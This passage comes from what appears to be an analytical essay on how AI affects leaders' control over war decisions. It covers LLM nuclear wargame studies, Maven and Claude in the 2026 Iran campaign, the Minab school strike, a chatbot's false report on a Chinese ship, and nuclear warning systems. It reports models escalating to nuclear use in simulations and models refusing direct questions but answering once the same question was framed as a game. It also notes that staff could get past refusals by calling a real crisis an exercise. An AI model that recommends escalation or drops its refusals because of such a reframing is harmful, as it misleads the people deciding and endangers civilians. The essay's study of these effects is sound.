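Part of the gap arises because one figure counts games and the other counts answers. A model has many chances to use nuclear weapons during a game but only one when it answers a question. Payne's 329 turns contained 658 choices. He counts 28 actions at 450 or above after which the game continued, and final turns could add at most 42 more. So between 4 and 11 percent of choices reached that level, which is still more than 2 percent but far below the rate of 20 games out of 21.

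The rest of the gap probably comes from what the experimenters asked for. In Payne's scoring, a concession lost ground and could not bring about a settlement, and the destruction of a city counted against a side only through its military losses. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory at no risk. A model that launches under such rules may simply be playing the game well. But the rules do not explain everything. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games by holding back when escalation would have helped it, and Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's English-language game when the two sides were level, although a launch would have won it.

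Models may also behave differently because the scenario is recognizably a game. When Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but they all took part once the same decision was a move in an academic exercise. Nuclear use was rare when Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Models might therefore give more cautious advice in a real crisis than in Payne's games. But refusals would frustrate military staff, who could most easily get around them by presenting the real crisis as an exercise.

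Small changes in wording had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when its side was already winning. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 percent. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the states' real policies.

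Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, so the rankings are already out of date. The sensitivity to wording has lasted longer, appearing in both the 2024 and 2026 experiments.

### People in the same position

People escalate in wargames too. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to failing and the Chinese team feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party. GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons in similar circumstances, when it was about to lose for good.

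In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, expert teams that began with de-escalatory actions turned aggressive in the second round 65 percent of the time. The models did so between 73 and 86 percent of the time, though the difference between GPT-4 and the expert teams could be due to chance. Rivera and colleagues say that people in comparable games tend to be more cautious than their models were. But Payne had no human players, so his games cannot show whether people in the same position, under the same scoring, would have conceded anything.

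Other games have put people in charge of automated weapons. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part in one at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025. Political staff and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders during a naval standoff with the United States. They had to advise President Xi on whether to switch on an AI system that had been 95 percent accurate in tests. It could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and respond to an attack faster than any person. Every group insisted that a human give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard, and the two countries came close to all-out war.

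The designers of the Hoover game seem to have scripted the malfunction, so the game does not show that human approval fails. Lamparth and colleagues used a game from the same programme in which participants played the American side, the president used the weapon whatever they advised, and it always misfired. The players' choices are more informative. Keating's groups kept human approval under pressure, which is evidence against the idea that people will readily hand over control in a crisis. But the experts in the American version made much the same choices whether the weapon's accuracy was high or low. The West Point cadets, by contrast, relied more on an adviser that had passed extensive tests.

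Players gave up more control in an earlier wargame at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which both sides had autonomous weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports that, to signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their weapons had, and that the weapons' speed led to unintended escalation.

Keating relays an example from Michael Horowitz of why a leader might hand a decision to machines. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could have announced that machines would fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line, without waiting for his order. Moscow might have found that threat more believable than one he could withdraw. Kennedy would have gained influence over the Soviet decision by giving up influence over his own, but a machine's mistake about one ship could then have started a war. Here the leader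 chooses to lose influence, unlike in the cases the erosion argument describes, and the loss directly affects a strategic decision. A single game cannot show how often leaders would make that choice, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

Automation does not seem to make every crisis feel more dangerous. CSIS ran games in which experienced players faced a rival that relied on AI to varying degrees. It concluded that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to change how risky players considered escalation, but expected AI to affect which military responses they chose.

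Training against AI players could also influence leaders long before a crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary in an Arctic crisis, to test whether software could credibly imitate a state. If such an adversary behaved like the models in Payne's games, officers who practised against it would learn to expect no concessions from a real rival.

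### From advice to influence

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to delegate a launch. The models would influence these decisions as advisers. Even if a model recommended a nuclear threat in every crisis, a president who rejected that advice whenever the threat seemed wrong would keep full influence over the decision. Simulations without a president cannot show how many presidents would do this.

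The simulations suggest that some of the influence that leaders lose might pass to the aides who write the prompts. If one sentence in a prompt can change a recommendation from restraint to attack, the aide may have more influence than the president who reads the answer. For example, an aide who adds that the opportunity ends tonight may get a different plan from one who leaves that out.

Leaders could also lose some control to chance. Jensen and colleagues put each prompt to each model five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the prompts about escalation. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw all five answers would know that the model's advice varied. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends using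 AI in roughly this way, to explore how a crisis might get out of control rather than to choose what to do. If the president saw only one answer, they would have no way of knowing that another run might have produced the opposite advice, and an aide who had seen all five could pass on whichever one they preferred.

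## From choosing targets to choosing war: the 2026 campaign against Iran

In most of the simulations, no human leader made the decisions. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a president gave the order and his commanders used AI heavily to carry it out. The war is therefore the best available test of the erosion argument's third premise, that people lose influence over strategic decisions as well as over individual strikes.

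US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets within 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says they struck that many in about one month. Using the 38-day figure, the average after the first day was about 320 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

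### What Maven does

Palantir's Maven Smart System was at the centre of the targeting. It gathers data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and puts them on one screen. It then classifies the objects detected, for example as launchers or radars, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. It can also propose a way to attack each target, taking account of fuel and available munitions. Staff assemble a strike plan by clicking and dragging, and the plan goes to human reviewers and then to a commander. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

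Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven, but accounts of what it did differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scanned and summarised documents. According to Military Times, it also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, says officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

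These accounts could all be true of different users, but they imply different amounts of influence. A model that summarises can leave out an important detail, while one that ranks largely determines what a hurried reviewer looks at first. The briefs are the most relevant to strategic decisions because they are the only routine way in these accounts that a language model's output reached senior people, although nobody has reported how senior they were.

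Maven was poor at recognising objects when the Pentagon last released figures. In 2024 data cited by Military Times, the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then. Those figures matter most for things that move or hide, but much of the opening attack struck fixed sites that US intelligence had listed years earlier.

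Some of the gains from AI had little to do with choosing targets. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who hears about a missile battery sooner has more control over what happens next.

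### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections. The fullest account is Bloomberg's reconstruction, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials involved in the inquiry who spoke anonymously.

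Reported death tolls differ. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 killed, including 123 children, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg's earlier report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), put the total at nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children.

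The error was years old. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Between 2013 and 2016 a wall went up between the school and the compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Other people reviewed the building several more times but never updated that database. The Decoder describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years behind schedule.

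In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check how they fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of that work took minutes. The Minab site was labelled in the system as a Revolutionary Guard facility and was recommended as a target for the first day.

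People then reviewed it. The usual sequence includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the label stayed high throughout. Some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected it to, and no one has shown that it made such checks. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

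The military had also lost a human check on its targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. It is uncertain whether a review would have found the school, but mapping the civilians around a target was part of these teams' job.

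### People or software

Albergotti's sources, former military officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame humans. They say the compound was a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list the United States compiled over decades. According to them, analysts failed to see the changes in the images or to enter what they knew. An internet search would have turned up the school. Albergotti concludes that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can take in far more information than the people who maintain the list.

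That view is right about where the error came from, since the false label existed before Maven handled it, but it doesn't establish why the strike went ahead. Without software, the staff could hardly have prepared 1,000 targets in a few days, so planners would have had to attack later or leave some sites out. They might have left out Minab, or kept it because the Guard's naval division was high on CENTCOM's list. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell which, and the inquiry itself may not be able to.

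As with the Air Force's machine-written plans, more output at the same error rate means more errors. If one in 1,000 entries on a target list is wrong, an attack on 1,000 sites will hit one wrong site on average. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

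The reviewers had no influence over this strike, by the measure that separated Reyes from Lund. Any of them would presumably have refused it had they known about the school, but it went ahead. Unlike Lund, who may never have looked, they could have examined the file carefully and still approved the strike, because every stage relied on the same wrong record. Another reviewer with the same file would not have helped. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies already. Maven could therefore have given the reviewers more influence if somebody had asked for that function earlier.

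The case therefore supports the second premise for single strikes, although software was only one of several causes. How the case bears on strategic decisions is a separate question.

### Four decisions

| Decision | Who made it | Known part of AI |
|---|---|---|
| To go to war | President Trump | None publicly known |
| What the war was for | The president and his officials | None publicly known |
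| How fast to strike | The administration, then CENTCOM | Made the pace possible |
| Which sites to hit | CENTCOM's staff and commanders | Recommended and ranked targets |

No public account describes the president going to war because of a machine's estimate. Tabatabai and Curlee, in *Bir otopsi* ("An autopsy"), trace what they call a fiasco to Trump's war on the "deep state", his name for career officials he distrusts. Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, suspects that AI played a part. He quotes an unnamed diplomat who thinks Washington underestimated Iran's resilience and overestimated the chances of regime change, and suggests that flattering, unreliable AI advice may have contributed. But he only presumes that officials used AI for strategy, and governments have often underestimated their enemies without it.

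Automation could also have influenced the decision indirectly. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before Tehran could respond, which is practical only if a staff can prepare a very large attack quickly. If software made that option available, and the option made war look quick and easy, then automation affected the president's choice even though nobody asked a machine whether to fight. In this variant of the three-plans problem, the software would add an attractive plan to the list instead of removing a mild one. This is plausible, but the public record doesn't include the plans that commanders showed the president or anything else that would confirm it.

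Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting systems are built to produce as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. Commanders can report the number of targets struck every morning, but progress towards a settlement is hard to quantify, so leaders who follow the strike count may come to treat it as the goal.

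The results fit his description. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found in June that none of the president's stated goals had been met. According to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking US forces in late November, along with the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade.

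It is much harder to show that AI caused the confusion. O'Connor's title blames AI, but the former officials he cites think the systems largely did what their makers designed them to do. He also recalls that General Curtis LeMay spoke of running out of targets in Korea, as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did in Afghanistan. Neither had a system like Maven, so American leaders can evidently mistake destruction for progress without AI. Feldstein's claim would be stronger with evidence that leaders with faster targeting make this mistake more often or take longer to correct it.

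The war's length is evidence against the idea that the software was driving it. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". If the supply of targets had determined how long the fighting lasted, it should have wound down around then, but the confrontation continued into November. The president does seem to have had little influence over when it would end, and he and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterms. But he had little influence because Iran kept fighting, a problem leaders have always faced in war.

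The pace of the strikes shows the link between strategy and automation most clearly. The administration's choice to hit Iran very hard at once left less time to review each target. A strategic decision made by people therefore reduced the influence of other people, further down the chain of command, over individual strikes. The erosion argument also depends on an effect in the opposite direction, from automated targeting up to strategic decisions. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Maven's speed forced the president to decide anything sooner than he wished, and as the attacker, the United States could choose the day.

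Gaza raises a similar question about pace. Arab News reports that Israel used several systems there to generate targets and plan strikes, including Lavender and another called Gospel, and that analysts went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. A shortage of targets used to limit how long an air force could keep bombing, and leaders who ran short had to decide whether to stop or try something else. Without that shortage, a campaign could continue by default, which would be an effect on strategy. But Israel's government also had political reasons for fighting on, so the increase in targets does not establish that automation prolonged the campaign. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI can obscure people's feeling of responsibility for mistakes, which can make them more willing to use force. Testing that would require comparing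 leaders' willingness to fight with and without such systems.

### The Chinese ship

The closest known case of an AI error reaching the strategic level came in the spring of 2026, during the war, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The case has no reported link to Maven. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources.

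Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* explains how the report came about. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the US special operations headquarters for the Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air for the boarding when the operation was called off. One source called the report "entirely false".

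The second use of AI may have been the more dangerous one. An officer who saw a doubtful chatbot answer might recognise it as such and ask for the manifest, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has checked it. At each step up the chain, readers had less chance of knowing where the claim came from. According to Wattan's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, Brianna Rosen, a former adviser on the US National Security Council, says more generally that machines now influence decisions before those decisions reach the person responsible.

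One source told CNN that the episode almost started a war between the United States and China. That is probably an exaggeration, since navies have boarded foreign ships without starting wars and Beijing could have chosen how to respond. Still, sending armed Americans onto a Chinese ship during a Middle Eastern war would have been an escalation involving another great power, over a cargo that did not exist. The president might have faced a crisis with China that he had not chosen.

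The boarding did not happen, so somebody or something caught the mistake in time. The reports don't make clear whether a routine check found it or somebody happened to ask the right question. A routine check would be much more reassuring, because it would suggest that the system can handle such errors, at least when there are days to spare.

### The dispute over Claude

Leaders can also lose influence by depending on a tool they would rather not use. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested this, because the government tried to get rid of Claude just as the war began.

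Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on the 26th (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026, with dates taken from a court opinion). On the 27th Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing Claude out. The next day the United States attacked Iran with Claude running inside Maven. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal "as soon as practical", with a limit of 180 days.

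The software stayed for about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September, and several described it as embedded in Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play".

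Most of this use complied with the order, which allowed six months, and the overrun was about a month. Hegseth had concluded that Claude was a risk to national security but still used it when the war began the next day, presumably because removing it would have disrupted the targeting. A department that needs seven months to change its model cannot change it during a crisis. If officials had discovered on the second day of the war that the model was ranking targets badly, they could have told staff to ignore it, but they had no replacement ready. Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

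The government eventually succeeded in replacing Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI and others, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer models. The episode is therefore evidence that the government depended on AI in general, but only temporarily on one supplier. In March, within weeks of the Minab strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a permanent programme and pushed every branch of the military to adopt it by September.

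On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one procurement law, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under another, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The second law, unlike the first, covers risks from a supplier with no hostile intent. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court appears not to have decided on that request by early December, and the Pentagon can still exclude Claude.

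The appeals court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people could die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This fear is also about human influence, because if a supplier's training can make a tool refuse to work during a battle, the supplier has some say in the outcome. The Pentagon's remedy returns that say to commanders. It also removes a possible obstacle to orders that a commander should not have given, so whether it improves decisions depends on the commander.

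### "Computer says, 'war'?"

A month before the war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argued in *Computer says, “war”?* that research on military AI has concentrated on the battlefield and neglected the decision to fight. They expect existing AI systems to contribute more directly to such decisions, a change they call "imminent and inevitable".

They describe two ways it could happen. The first is automated self-defence, in which machines take an action that amounts to starting a war, for example when two countries' underwater drones clash or software responds to a cyberattack on its own. The second is decision support, in which machines inform the people deciding, for example by forecasting what a rival will do. They add that AI already contributes indirectly by helping to collect and analyse intelligence.

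They give three reasons for their prediction. AI is already common in other serious decisions, such as those of courts and doctors. It would help leaders assess threats and forecast the consequences of acting or waiting. And states feel they must keep an advantage over their rivals.

The first reason is the weakest, because decisions on war are too rare to provide a record comparable to medicine's. A hospital can check its software against thousands of similar patients. Leaders may adopt software for decisions on war anyway, but its success in medicine is a poor reason to expect it to be reliable about war.

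The point about usefulness is stronger. A president wondering whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz would want the best available forecast, and a good one might have prevented some of what followed. AI would then increase the president's influence by bringing the outcome closer to what the president wanted. Erskine and Miller worry instead that leaders will mistake fluent text for judgement and defer to it. They say that language models do not seek truth and only predict the next symbol. That is a questionable account of today's systems, but their concern does not depend on it, because people over-rely on accurate systems too.

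Competition explains the spread of AI in targeting better than it explains AI's influence on decisions to start wars. A government considering an attack seldom has to hurry, so the argument applies better to self-defence, the first of the two routes.

Erskine and Miller also write that American technology companies had already joined the military contest and dropped limits they had set themselves. In 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on weapons, and in 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic kept two limits and lost its place, and competitors replaced it within months.

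The war with Iran provides no known example of automated self-defence starting or widening a conflict, which is one of their two routes. The Chinese ship is a serious example of the indirect influence they describe. Nothing published so far shows a leader consulting a machine about whether to fight, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for direct advice to leaders. Influence through intelligence reports, however, has already begun.

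### What would show an effect on strategy

Much of the missing evidence probably exists in classified files. The most useful would be the briefs that reached the president and his advisers before 28 February. Investigators could trace each important judgement to its source, find out which ones a model had written or ranked, and ask analysts to redo those from the raw intelligence. The third premise would have strong support if the analysts often reached different conclusions and officials remembered relying on the original judgements, but very little if the machine-made parts concerned only the location of radars.

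CENTCOM has prepared for war with Iran for decades, so historians could also compare the options it offered in 2026 with those it offered before Maven. If the premise is correct, large, fast attacks will have become more prominent, and slower options, such as a blockade, will have moved down the list or dropped out. Historians would also need to know who asked for the change, because if the president demanded a massive attack, the change would not show that he had lost influence to his staff's software.

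Another test is what happened after July, when CENTCOM had nearly run out of targets. Commanders with software that can always produce more might have started to accept less important sites, or new kinds of site such as bridges and power stations. If the staff added new kinds of target because they needed something to strike, and the president learned of it only afterwards, automated targeting would have widened the war without a strategic decision. If White House officials reviewed each new kind first and sometimes refused, people were still deciding how far the war would go.

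## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

A president who is told that nuclear missiles are in the air may have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire back, whereas the United States chose the day its war with Iran began. If automation takes influence over strategic decisions away from leaders, the loss should therefore be easiest to find in nuclear decisions. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order or prevent nuclear use. It has relied on automatic sensors and computers for more than sixty years, so its record is much longer than Maven's.

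### From alert to launch order

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. Governments keep the details of their response secret, but accounts by former American officials suggest a sequence roughly like this:

| Step | Minutes after the enemy launch |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust | 1 |
| Warning officers assess whether the report is genuine | 1 to 4 |
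| Commanders confer and reach the president while radars look for the missiles | 4 to 12 |
| The president hears the options and decides | 12 to 20 |
| The order goes out, crews check it, and missiles leave their silos | 20 to 25 |
| Enemy warheads arrive | 30 |

During the assessment, officers check that the sensors are working and consider whether an enemy attack is plausible at that moment. Senior commanders then join a conference call, and somebody has to find the president, who may be asleep or in a car. The president hears the options, picks one and proves their identity with a code from a card. Nobody else has to approve the decision. Two-person crews check the order and turn their keys, and after that nobody can recall the missiles.

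The president gets about eight minutes of a missile's half-hour flight to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less. The other steps in the table take about 17 minutes, so the president would have no time to decide unless everyone hurried.

Software could give some of this time back. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI might detect an attack and combine intelligence about it faster than people can, and that even a few minutes matter. If it cut the time before the president joins the call from 12 minutes to eight, the president would have 12 minutes to decide instead of eight. The rival can't use up the saved time by automating its own staff, as it could in the blockade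 case, because better software doesn't make a ballistic missile arrive sooner. It could build weapons that leave less time to respond, though, and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles as examples. Even so, the argument that automation gives leaders more control is stronger for missile warning than for almost anything else in war.

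The deadline is also partly a matter of policy. Silos are fixed targets, so their missiles have to launch before the enemy warheads land. Submarines at sea would survive, so a president willing to lose the silos could wait hours to find out whether the attack was real and who had launched it.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the warning centre near Moscow. He had no authority over nuclear weapons, and his job was to judge such reports and pass them on. He decided that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had misled the satellites.

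Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would start with far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also distrusted the system because it was new. He later said that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, he greatly influenced what the Kremlin was told that night, although he had no formal authority over its response.

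Schwartz and Horowitz write that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation immediately. The leaders might instead have waited for radar data, as he did, and nobody can know which they would have done. The incident is good evidence that one officer's judgement changed the warning, but weaker evidence that it prevented a war.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that automation bias will lead the next person in Petrov's position to trust the machine. Petrov doubted the warning because the system was untried and its report was implausible. An officer whose system had been right for ten years, and which displayed the false launch next to a matching exhaust signature, would have had less reason to doubt it. But a better system might also have recognised the sunlight and raised no alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman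 was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to tell from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. It could also notice that a sensor is failing, which could be valuable because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

### How much an alert proves

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way on a given occasion. The system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of occasions without one. Ten million such occasions would include 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The other 9,999,000 occasions would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alerts, or 9 percent, would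 be for real attacks.

If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alert, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack | alert) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Chance of attack before the alert | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alert means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
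| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |

Perfect detection would barely change the probability that an alert is real. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it substantially, but only to about 50 percent, so the president would still be deciding whether to kill millions of people at even odds. The assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack is also probably too high for peacetime. If the system made one judgement a day, that chance would imply a nuclear attack about every 27 years, and there has been none since 1945. With a chance of one in a million and the original false alarm rate, an alert would mean an attack only about 0.1 percent of the time.

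Adding a second sensor helps much more than improving the first. If radars have the same error rates as the satellites and their mistakes are independent, an alert from both means an attack about 99 percent of the time. American practice is therefore to seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. But if one in ten of the satellites' false alarms also appeared on the radar display, the figure would fall to about 50 percent. Software that merges the two data streams could cause this, for instance by giving more weight to a faint radar echo because the satellites have reported a launch. To preserve the benefit of two sensors, designers would have to keep the two analyses separate until a person sees both.

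The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the alert is the same and only the belief about the rival has changed. That belief comes from officials' reading of the rival's intentions, not from the sensors. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that AI may lack. Militaries are now automating parts of that reading too. Suppose software that analyses intelligence persuaded a staff that a rival was preparing to strike, and the staff's estimate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. They would then judge a signal probably real that they would previously have judged probably false, even if the warning system contained no AI. Soviet fears were high when Petrov made his decision, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

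### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which could arrange retaliation after the country's leaders were dead. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its link to the leadership still worked and, if not, transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active.

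The best argument for such a system is that it lets leaders wait. Leaders who expect the first warheads to kill them and leave nobody able to retaliate have to decide whether to launch based on warning signals alone. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait for actual explosions, which rules out false alarms such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. An enemy also gains much less by killing them. On this argument, Perimeter would have increased Soviet leaders' influence, because it made them less likely to start a war they did not want over a false alarm.

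Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American equivalent in 2019, arguing that newer weapons leave too little time to respond. In the introduction to its interview with Vaddi, ChinaTalk maintains that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. A plausible reason is that the United States keeps a larger share of its deployed warheads on submarines, which are hard to find.

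However, the system could mistake a smaller disaster for the destruction of the state. A single accidental explosion combined with a communications failure would look much like a successful attack on Moscow. Leaders who were alive but out of contact, and perhaps trying to arrange a ceasefire, would then lose their say in whether the war became total. The officer in the bunker would keep a human involved in the decision, but would have little information beyond what the system reported and no time or means to get more.

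A version built on machine learning would have further weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such systems are opaque, that enemies might hack them, and that there is no data from a real nuclear war to train them on. They also recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be undone. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch highly risky and recommends that states avoid it. Nearly all scholars, including those fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

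Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it would have failed if it was meant to frighten the United States, but it could still have reassured the leaders themselves. For a government that has only vulnerable missiles and an exposed capital, something like Perimeter may be less dangerous than launching on warning, but a government with submarines at sea can wait without such a system.

### Are automated threats more believable?

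A leader might also automate nuclear retaliation to win a crisis, as in Horowitz's hypothetical example of Kennedy putting machines in charge of the blockade line. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would usually be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer, so Schwartz and Horowitz expected threats to be more believable if a machine would carry them out.

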